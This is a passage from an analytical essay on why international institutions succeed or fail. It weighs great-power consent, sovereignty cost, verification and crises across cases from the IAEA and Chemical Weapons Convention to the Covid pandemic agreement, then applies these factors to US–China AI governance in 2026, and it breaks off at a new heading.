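| ICANN handover | 6, in private hands | Yes | Snowden | Public file, users' committee | 2 (2014–16) | Working |

Some of these entries are debatable. The seabed authority took four years to set up if counted from the informal talks of 1990, but 27 if counted from Pardo's speech. The United States signed the 1994 terms, so it is listed here as a state that consented without joining. Kyoto's enforcement branch did enforce the rules on how countries counted emissions, but its main penalty never took effect.

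### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Great-power consent is necessary if no proposal succeeds without it, and sufficient if every proposal that has it succeeds. A successful body that lacked consent would disprove the first claim, and a failed proposal that had it would disprove the second.

If success means producing a working body, six of the twelve proposals succeeded: the IAEA, Euratom, the 1994 seabed terms, the IPCC, the Montreal Protocol and the ICANN handover. The pivotal states had consented to all six, while at least one pivotal state had rejected or stayed out of each of the other six. Consent therefore looks necessary and sufficient for success.

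The split is suspiciously neat, and part of it comes from the definitions. The third stage of adoption requires the pivotal states to join, so a proposal can hardly reach the fourth stage without them. A fairer test would use those governments' views when the proposal was new. Moscow was dismissive of Eisenhower's proposed agency in 1953, the European Community resisted cuts in CFCs, and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until 1991 and India until 1992. All of them later agreed, so early consent is not necessary. Governments can still bargain after an early refusal, and much of that bargaining is about sovereignty cost.

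The level of authority proposed does not predict success. Five of the ten proposals for powers at level 4 or above led to working bodies, as did one of the two for lesser powers. A better predictor is how much the body would have taken from the pivotal states in practice. The IAEA and Euratom did not restrict those states' weapons, the ICANN handover removed a power the United States had barely used, and the American government expected to gain far more from the Montreal Protocol than it lost. For a proposal to succeed, it therefore looks close to necessary that the pivotal states give up little relative to what they gain.

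Asking states to give up little sovereignty is clearly not enough to win a great power's consent, since the United States refused the mild 2012 treaty and ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC in 2026. Governments also care about who will control a body later, and an agreement that demands little now may do nothing to ease that concern.

The table's other two columns, prior shock and ease of verification, explain less. The proposed Hague authority followed a shock but was never created, while the IPCC was created without one. The plan for internet naming failed even though verification would have been easy, since anyone can read the root zone file. However, every working body that polices its members has something outsiders can count, such as fuel rods or chemical output.

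So great-power consent separates the successes from the failures better than sovereignty cost does, but it is also much closer to the outcome it is meant to explain. I would treat sovereignty cost as one of the main things governments weigh when deciding whether to consent. If that is right, the power view is correct about whose decision matters, and the design view explains some of what can change that decision.

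### Combinations that never occur

Three combinations are missing from the table. No body failed to start after all the pivotal states had agreed to its text. No body at level 4 or above carried out its full mandate while a pivotal state refused to take part. Kyoto came closest, but it did not bind the United States. No great power surrendered weapons to an international body or opened its military sites to one.

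A combination of factors with no cases may be impossible, or it may never have been tried. If consent, cost, crisis and verification each took two values, there would be 16 combinations, so twelve cases would leave at least four empty even if all 16 were possible.

### How little twelve cases can prove

Take the rule that working bodies leave the great powers' weapons alone. If Kyoto counts as a success, the rule holds in seven successes out of seven. Suppose that the rule actually fails in a share p of all such bodies. The chance of seeing no exception in seven independent cases is then

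(1 − p)⁷

If p is 10%, this comes to 0.48, so a rule that fails one time in ten would look perfect almost half the time. To find the highest failure rate that the seven cases leave plausible, set the expression equal to 0.05, the usual threshold for 95% confidence:

(1 − p)⁷ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

The true exception rate could be about 35%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 successes without an exception.

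Even this result is generous, because the cases are not independent. Five of the seven also had nothing to do with weapons, so they could hardly have broken the rule. For the two that involved weapons, the same calculation gives 78%.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception to the rule. It opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, the year the United States, Russia and China joined. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the OPCW, the convention's agency, watched. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American.

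The OPCW has strong formal powers. Wasil and colleagues list routine inspections, fact-finding missions into alleged use, and challenge inspections, in which one member demands a search of another. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it, so a great power cannot block one alone. The host may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and this "managed access" reduces the loss of secrecy.

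The great powers accepted the terms of the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly because they had little use for chemical weapons. Gas works badly against troops with masks and suits, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production. Neither had to disarm first and trust the other to follow, the problem that had divided them in 1946. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so the American chemical industry wanted the Senate to ratify it.

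Sovereignty still limited the convention's inspections. The US Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis, and a 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. By 2025 no government had requested a challenge inspection. Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, later used chemical weapons again and lost some of its rights as a member. The convention shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection of a military technology, though they had largely decided to do without this one.

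### War crimes

The International Criminal Court is harder to explain by great-power consent. In Rome in 1998, 120 states voted for its statute and seven, including the United States and China, voted against it. Russia signed in 2000 but never ratified. The court opened anyway and has convicted people.

The International Criminal Court could start without the great powers because it needed nothing they controlled. Its members could pay for judges and a prison and hand over suspects found on their own soil. Under a CFC ban, by contrast, factories in a large country outside the treaty can undo the members' effort. The court also takes a case only when national courts are unable or unwilling to act, so a country with working courts can expect to keep most of its own cases.

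The International Criminal Court's reach depends on who is protecting the suspect. The Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025, after the Duterte family fell out with his successor. Mongolia, a member of the court, hosted Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite its duty to arrest him under the court's warrant. The court can also claim jurisdiction over citizens of non-members for crimes on a member's territory, and the United States has imposed sanctions on court officials for using that power.

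Not every international body therefore needs great-power consent. A body needs the consent of the states that control whatever it needs access to. In many of the court's cases those states are small or medium-sized, but for atomic energy in 1946 they were the two strongest in the world.

### Coal and steel

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Armies depended on these industries, and the two countries had been at war five years earlier. Six countries signed the treaty in April 1951, and the Authority began work in August 1952.

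The states that joined the European Coal and Steel Community gave up very different amounts of sovereignty. The occupying powers limited West German steel output, and since 1949 an international authority had controlled the sale of coal and steel from the Ruhr. By joining, West Germany exchanged foreign control for shared control and gained an equal vote, so it arguably gained sovereignty overall. France gave up more, but it needed Ruhr coal and expected the Americans to lift the limits on German industry soon. A common authority would preserve some French influence afterward. The United States supported the plan, though it could have wrecked it.

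France also required any country joining the talks to accept the High Authority. Britain, which mined more coal than any of the six, refused and stayed out. The others went ahead because a plan to bind France and Germany together could work without Britain.

The Authority could fine companies and tax their output, but the owners kept their mines and mills. It needed the member governments' consent to impose production quotas in a crisis, and they refused in 1959, when unsold coal was piling up. Enemies were able to pool control of a war industry when one of them was under occupation and stood to gain by joining. Nobody could offer the Soviet Union or the United States such a bargain in 1946.

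### Larger samples

Statistical studies cover far more bodies, but governments had already created most of them, so these studies provide more evidence about the last stage of adoption than about the first three.

Losing a powerful member seems to kill few international organisations. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, analyses 532 organisations between 1815 and 2014 and finds that one state's departure made no measurable difference to survival. When a third of the members left, the risk of death roughly tripled. Regional powers such as Brazil, Germany or the United States announced departures in 39 organisation-years (an organisation-year is one organisation observed for one year). None of those organisations died in the same year, and only two died later. In the statistical model, a regional power's departure is associated with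 a fall of about 100% in the risk of death, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute to reforms by the remaining members and to powerful states returning.

I doubt the estimate can support such a strong conclusion. Only 0.7% of organisation-years in the data end in a death, so 39 organisation-years would produce about 0.27 deaths on average even if the departures had no effect, and the chance of seeing none would be about 76%. It is safer to conclude that a great power's exit rarely kills a body quickly. Survival is also a weak measure of success, since a body that holds one plenary meeting in ten years can still count as alive.

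International organisations die fairly often over longer periods. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that over a third of the organisations in a standard dataset had died. Her own list has 561 bodies founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them had died, about half within twenty years of their founding. Nearly half of the 218 merged with another body or passed their work to a successor. Small organisations died more often than large ones, but failing bodies also lose members, so size may partly result from success. When bodies with successors are counted as survivors, security organisations, which tend to have the highest sovereignty cost, also had the highest death rate.

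Other bodies survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. Dead organisations were those that a standard yearbook no longer listed or called inactive. Zombies were still active, but their members traded less with each other than their size, distance and other basic features would predict. This measure can mislead, because trade may be low for reasons outside an organisation's control, and an organisation may succeed at something else. ECOWAS, for example, did little for trade but became good at peacekeeping. Still, a list of treaties in force would greatly overstate how many bodies do what their founders intended.

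Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active when their staff could make policy independently and their headquarters were in cities where good people wanted to work. Giving staff that independence is a form of delegation, which governments often cut to make a proposal acceptable. A drafter who lowers the sovereignty cost in this way may therefore persuade more governments to sign, but the resulting body may become less active over time.

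The largest review of treaty effects, published by Steven Hoffman and co-authors in 2022, points to the same difficulty. Their ten-year project went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Democracy Without Borders. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security), the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

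*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a definite consequence, such as a fine or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This seems to conflict with Wasil and colleagues' conclusion that verification is essential. Both findings can be right, because oversight in many treaties means a committee reading governments' own reports, and because inspection may achieve little when violations have no consequences.

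The review also doesn't prove that adding penalties to a treaty would make it work, because states may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. This kind of selection probably also explains part of the review's oddest result, that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also did better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

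### Proposals that left few records

None of these studies has a control group, a gap that Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) describe in *International Nonregimes*. If scientists campaigned for every successful environmental treaty, their campaigning may look essential, but they may have campaigned just as hard where no treaty followed.

To start filling the gap, they examined six problems that had no binding treaty at the time: competition policy, information privacy, deforestation, coral reefs, tactical nuclear weapons and small arms. (Governments have since adopted an Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms, but the United States and Russia are not parties.) Great-power opposition accounts for much of the list. The United States and Brazil led the resistance to a forest convention, and the United States would not bring its competition law closer to the European approach.

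Coral reefs are the most useful of the six because no great power opposed protecting them. The United States, Japan, France and Australia all supported reef protection and helped to found an international initiative. Tourism and drug companies had reasons to want it, and no organised interest opposed it. Yet governments never began to negotiate a treaty. Dimitrov and colleagues think the main reason was that scientists could not show that the loss of one country's reefs harmed another, so each government could look after its own. Great-power support is therefore not sufficient unless governments also believe they need one another's help. The twelve cases could not have shown this, because in all of them at least some governments already thought that national action was not enough.

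Failures missing from the record cannot refute a claim that a condition is necessary, because only successes test that claim, although a forgotten success could. A claim that a condition is sufficient is much more vulnerable, since a single well-supported proposal that was dropped with little record would refute it. Such proposals are easy to miss because a plan that reaches a vote at the United Nations leaves speeches and cables, while one that an official drops after two discouraging phone calls may leave a memo or nothing.

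Because some proposals are lost, the record may also understate the great powers' influence. Diplomats seldom spend years on a text that they expect Washington, Moscow or Beijing to reject, so those governments often never have to refuse. If the plans dropped early are mostly the ambitious ones, the surviving record makes states look more willing to accept strong bodies than they are. Dimitrov and colleagues propose listing every issue on which a treaty was possible and could have benefited several states, including issues that never reached negotiations. That would be slow, and someone would have to judge for each issue whether a treaty had ever been possible.

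## Whether crises produce institutions

The claim that crises produce institutions can mean that crises make governments more likely to create an international body, make them create it sooner, or make them accept one with more authority. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others, because governments in a hurry may agree to a body with little authority.

The rival claim is that a shock affects only when the powers create an institution, and that they create what they already favoured. Drafts from before the shock, and any changes of mind after it, help to tell the two claims apart.

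### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link known as the hotline.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed something like the hotline before the Cuban missile crisis. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* records that the United States put "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government into a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and that the Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own draft in July. But each clause was part of a plan for general disarmament that was making no progress, and the Soviet Union would not separate its measures from the rest. In December, after the crisis, an American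 paper presented the link as a measure the two sides could agree on separately. The crisis seems to have made it possible to agree on the link without the larger plan. The White House (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step". It created a communications line with no international staff, so it does not reach even level 1.

The test ban had a longer history. The Soviet Union first proposed one in May 1955, according to the Arms Control Association, and formal talks with the United States and Britain began in 1958. The talks stalled over inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later lowered this to between 8 and 10. Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6, but Khrushchev would accept no more than 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would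 have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The United States had also suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. It would have allowed underground tests but banned those in the air, under water and in space, which are easier to detect from a distance. Khrushchev rejected this until the late spring of 1963, and the three governments signed a limited ban on 5 August. A pivotal state had accepted a plan it had refused before the crisis, as the crisis view predicts. However, the change came more than six months after the crisis, and Khrushchev had other reasons for it. Talks on a complete ban had failed again, Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech in June, and the Soviet Union wanted to isolate China, with which it was quarrelling. The three governments also reached agreement by dropping inspection, so they accepted less authority after the crisis than they had been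 negotiating before it.

Other crises had set the test ban back. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had left two main points to settle at a summit in Paris, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the chance of an agreement there was lost. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years. Anyone who cites the missile crisis as evidence that crises produce institutions should also count these two as counterevidence.

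### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

When India tested its nuclear device on 18 May 1974, countries that exported nuclear equipment had already formed the Zangger Committee. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* dates the committee to 1971. It kept a list of goods that members would export only under IAEA safeguards. The list left out the technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and France, a large exporter, was not a member.

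American officials had noticed both gaps before the test. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that a government committee proposed talks with other suppliers on 25 March, almost eight weeks before the test. The test therefore seems to have allowed an existing plan to go ahead, but it probably changed some minds as well. Secretary of State Kissinger had been dismissive of the non-proliferation treaty, but he approved consultations with other suppliers in June and decided in August to approach Moscow and Paris.

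France worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear countries, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. Kissinger therefore promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, met in London in April 1975 and finished their guidelines that November. Canada wanted members to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants. France refused, so the guidelines covered only what the suppliers sold and what customers made with it. The guidelines were voluntary, which puts the group at the soft end of level 3.

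Members continued to disagree about Canada's condition, and the group stopped meeting in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* says regular meetings resumed in 1991. By then, inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret programme. Members then adopted the condition, more than fifteen years after the test that had prompted the group. They later exempted India from it. The group now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, and is still voluntary.

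### Three nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board called for two treaties on 21 May and that experts from 62 states drafted them between 21 July and 15 August. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident. The Early Notification Convention, which entered into force within weeks, requires countries to report accidents that could affect others. The Assistance Convention sets out how countries ask for help and provide it.

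Governments had twice passed up a chance to make a binding treaty on nuclear emergencies. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes a mid-1960s draft on mutual assistance that the IAEA abandoned as unattainable. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands asked for a convention, but the experts thought it would take too long and preferred advisory rules. The IAEA issued two sets of guidelines, in 1984 and 1985, which the drafters of the 1986 conventions used as a starting point.

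Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are useful to compare because they involved the same agency and subject and were only seven years apart. Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant, while fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. Without that fallout, governments probably would not have accepted binding treaties in 1986. According to the IAEA's record, Hungary's delegate told the conference it was sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus.

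But the treaties require little. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer who contributed to the 2006 volume, points out that the country where an accident happens decides whether the accident could matter to other countries. The Soviet Union had denied that Chernobyl was harming other countries, so Pelzer thinks it could have stayed silent without breaking the notification treaty. An IAEA draft of the assistance treaty would have obliged countries to use their "best endeavours" to help, but the final text only obliges them to decide promptly whether they will. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, thinks both treaties show that countries were determined to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

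Rules on the plants themselves took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Members report on their own power stations and question one another's reports, but nobody can penalise them.

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led to even less. Switzerland proposed amending the safety convention to require countries to upgrade old reactors to prevent lasting contamination. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. The cause of the accident was well understood and a treaty already existed, but the upgrades would have been expensive for countries with many old reactors.

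### Two financial crises

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the G7 countries asked Hans Tietmeyer, head of the German central bank, how regulators could spot such dangers earlier. He recommended a forum to bring together the separate bodies that set standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. The Financial Stability Forum first met in April 1999. *Governing Financial Stability* (Pagliari, 2013) explains that the G7 preferred this gradual reform to a new regulator with power over national policies.

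The forum selected twelve sets of standards and urged every country to apply them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank checked progress, but only in countries that agreed to a review, and a government could stop them from publishing the results. The United States pressed emerging economies to accept these reviews but refused one itself until 2008. The forum's members discussed strains in the American housing market before the next crisis but did little about them.

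That crisis began in the American mortgage market in 2007 and became global when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Seven months later the leaders of the G20, a group that includes China, India and Brazil, turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. Members had to commit to applying international standards and undergoing regular peer reviews, according to *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), a press release from BIS, the central banks' own bank. By January 2010 every member, including those that had previously refused, had completed or was undergoing an assessment by the IMF and World Bank.

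Pagliari finds the result partly paradoxical, because governments strengthened a body that had achieved little before the crisis. That body already existed, though, and had produced 67 recommendations in April 2008. The board still has no power to punish a country and mostly works at level 3. But the United States accepted scrutiny it had refused for years, so this crisis did more than advance a plan Washington already favored.

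### Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. It later estimated that the pandemic had caused almost 15 million deaths in its first two years, far more than any other shock discussed here. Yet governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty until December 2021. They missed a deadline in May 2024 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran.

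The agreement leaves most decisions to states. It explicitly rules out giving the WHO authority to change national laws or order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. Countries promise to strengthen disease surveillance and encourage drug companies to share technology on terms the companies accept. Think Global Health describes one commitment as new in international law, a duty to work towards making medical products in more parts of the world.

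Negotiators put off the hardest part of the pandemic treaty, a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO about 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share. Member states moved the details to an annex because the talks had become contentious, according to *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (Ananthan, 2026).

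Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, which was due in May 2026. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries wanted everyone who received a pathogen to sign a binding contract on benefits when they received it. Those countries feared that they would otherwise hand over samples and again wait for vaccines. The WHO announced that the annual assembly of its members had extended the talks to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026.

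In September, a negotiator who had helped design the Pandemic Agreement warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That month's round of talks ended without consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). After another round in November, members repeated that they intended to finish the agreement's PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May*, 2026).

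The pandemic also led the United States, the WHO's largest contributor, to leave. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of Covid-19, and it took effect a year later. The order also withdrew American negotiators from the treaty talks. Trump had previously begun a withdrawal in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it. A shock can therefore turn a great power against an existing body that its government blames for what went wrong.

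Changes to existing health rules went faster. The International Health Regulations already bound nearly every country, and in June 2024 governments amended them to add a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, except for countries that had objected, including the United States.

The SARS outbreak of 2003 had changed the same regulations more deeply. Governments had been revising them slowly since 1995. SARS then spread from China after officials there had concealed the first cases, and the 2005 revision lets the WHO act on reports from unofficial sources and declare an emergency even if the affected country disagrees. That power is supranational, although the WHO can only issue recommendations after declaring an emergency.

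### What the faster cases had in common

| Shock | What existed beforehand | Time to an agreed text | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA guidelines | 5 months | Duty to report accidents, with a large loophole |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Forum | 7 months | Common standards and peer reviews |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Proposals for a hotline and a limited test ban | 8 to 9 months | A hotline, and a ban without inspection |
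| India's test, 1974 | Zangger Committee and an American plan | 18 months | Voluntary export rules |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Separate standard-setting bodies | 19 months | A forum |
| SARS, 2003 | A revision in progress | 2 years | WHO alerts without the affected country's consent |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 4 years | A non-binding declaration |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An abandoned draft | 5 to 6 years | Voluntary guidelines |
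| Covid-19, 2020 | International Health Regulations | 5 years, annex unfinished | National duties with no penalties |

Having a text ready seems to best explain how quickly governments act after a crisis. In the three cases where they took less than a year, they had a recent draft or a working body to build on. They had no draft treaty for Covid-19, and nearly two years passed before talks began. A text is not enough, though. The 1946 plan for atomic energy was ready early, and the nuclear safety convention was there to amend after Fukushima, but governments adopted neither the plan nor an amendment.

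Whether a crisis has a clear cause matters less. The financial crisis had dozens of causes, and governments still acted within months. Uncertainty about the cause probably does more damage when it becomes a dispute about blame, as it did between the United States and China over the origin of Covid-19.

The two financial crises had different results because they harmed the major powers to different degrees. When the damage was mainly in Asia, the G7 created a forum to improve other countries' regulation. When it reached New York and London, the G7 countries accepted reviews of their own regulation. But the United States left the WHO even after Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans. Rich countries had obtained vaccines early through their own contracts, so their governments could conclude that they would manage the next pandemic alone, which they could not do with fallout from a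 foreign reactor.

None of the quick agreements went above level 3. Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspections only after six years. Low-level agreements can also be slow. The Pandemic Agreement gives the WHO hardly any power over its members, but its annex would require companies to give up vaccines and countries to give up samples, which is hard to accept whatever the level.

These cases support the claim about speed fairly well, at least where a modest text was already available. The claim about higher authority rests mainly on the American reviews after 2008 and the health regulations after SARS. In most of the other cases, governments settled for what the most reluctant important state would tolerate.

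### How long attention lasts

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in American politics. He found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance policy in Congress, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready after each earthquake. His finding is consistent with the international cases.

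To test whether attention itself causes governments to act, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster competed with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics do not affect how badly an earthquake damages a town, so the difference must come largely from attention. But sending relief is much easier than joining a treaty, and it needs attention for only a few days.

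Public attention to a crisis also fades. Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that alarm about a problem usually gives way to discouragement once people see what a solution would require. In one of the better measurements of fading attention, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in flooded American communities rose by about 9% after a flood, then fell back until the effect had disappeared after nine years. Households are a loose comparison for governments, and the rate of decline surely differs between problems. Still, the Convention on Nuclear Safety took eight years and the pandemic annex is in its seventh year after the outbreak, long enough for much of the original alarm to pass.

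### Crises chosen with hindsight

Even a list that includes the shocks with no result can mislead, because in a field with frequent shocks, any new institution is likely to have one in its recent past. Suppose that shocks arrive at random, on average once every five years, and that a historian credits any shock in the three years before an institution. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − e^(−3/5) ≈ 0.45

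Even if crises had no effect, 45% of institutions would appear to follow one, and the figure would rise to 63% if a historian allowed up to five years between the crisis and the institution.

The twelve proposals compared earlier include failures, which removes some of this bias. Three of the five proposals that followed a shock led to a working body (60%), compared with three of the other seven (43%). But if the six successes were spread over the twelve proposals at random, at least three would fall among the five with a shock half the time. The comparison is far too small to show that crises make adoption more likely.

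Timing gives stronger evidence in individual cases. The IAEA had discussed emergency assistance since 1958 without producing a worldwide treaty, but its members adopted two within five months of Chernobyl. If such a treaty had been equally likely at any time between 1958 and 1986, the chance of one being adopted in those five months would have been about 1.5%. That figure overstates the evidence because Chernobyl was chosen after the fact, but the IAEA's board commissioned the treaties in direct response to the accident, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

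## How far the conditions hold for AI in 2026

AI had its first widely reported accidents in 2026. The UN Security Council discussed them in September, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Most speakers wanted more international rules, but the United States, whose companies build the strongest models, did not.

### What Washington and Beijing would accept

In his speech to the General Assembly the day before, on 22 September, President Trump had said that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On the same day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The Center on International Cooperation's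 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

At the Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator. He urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and France wanted an international framework. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in their position.

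The American refusal does not depend on the terms of any particular draft. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Kratsios rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" at a UN meeting a year earlier. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 another official, Jacob Helberg, offered partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework. A milder text would probably not change the American position, as with the Dubai telecommunication treaty of 2012.

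The refusal also fits Krasner's argument that a country has little use for an international body when it leads in a technology and expects to manage the dangers at home. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He thought China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Groves was similarly confident that the Soviet Union was many years from building a bomb, and his estimate was about 16 years too long.

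China sounds more willing. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. However, China has not had to vote on a treaty that would send inspectors into Chinese laboratories, and it risks little by supporting the UN while the United States is sure to refuse. The Soviet Union endorsed inspection in similarly general terms in November 1946. China also leads an AI organisation of its own, which gives it another reason to speak well of international governance.

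Which states are pivotal depends on what the body would control. A body that tested frontier models would need the United States and China. One that tracked chips would also need Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print them.

### What the two governments wrote down

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. It also records an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two governments would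 tell each other. The 1963 hotline agreement, by contrast, had an annex specifying the cables and equipment.

The United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kratsios added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's written account says the two sides can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but Beijing said only that it "respects" the change (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*).

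The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced bigger claims but put less in writing. Trump said the United States and China had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and doesn't define the phrase either. In China's written account, Xi calls for coordination to prevent security risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in it. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the same gathering.

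Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House had put in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, but either government could later deny having made it.

The rivalry between the United States and China continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI the main focus, although the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

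### What the new Congress could change

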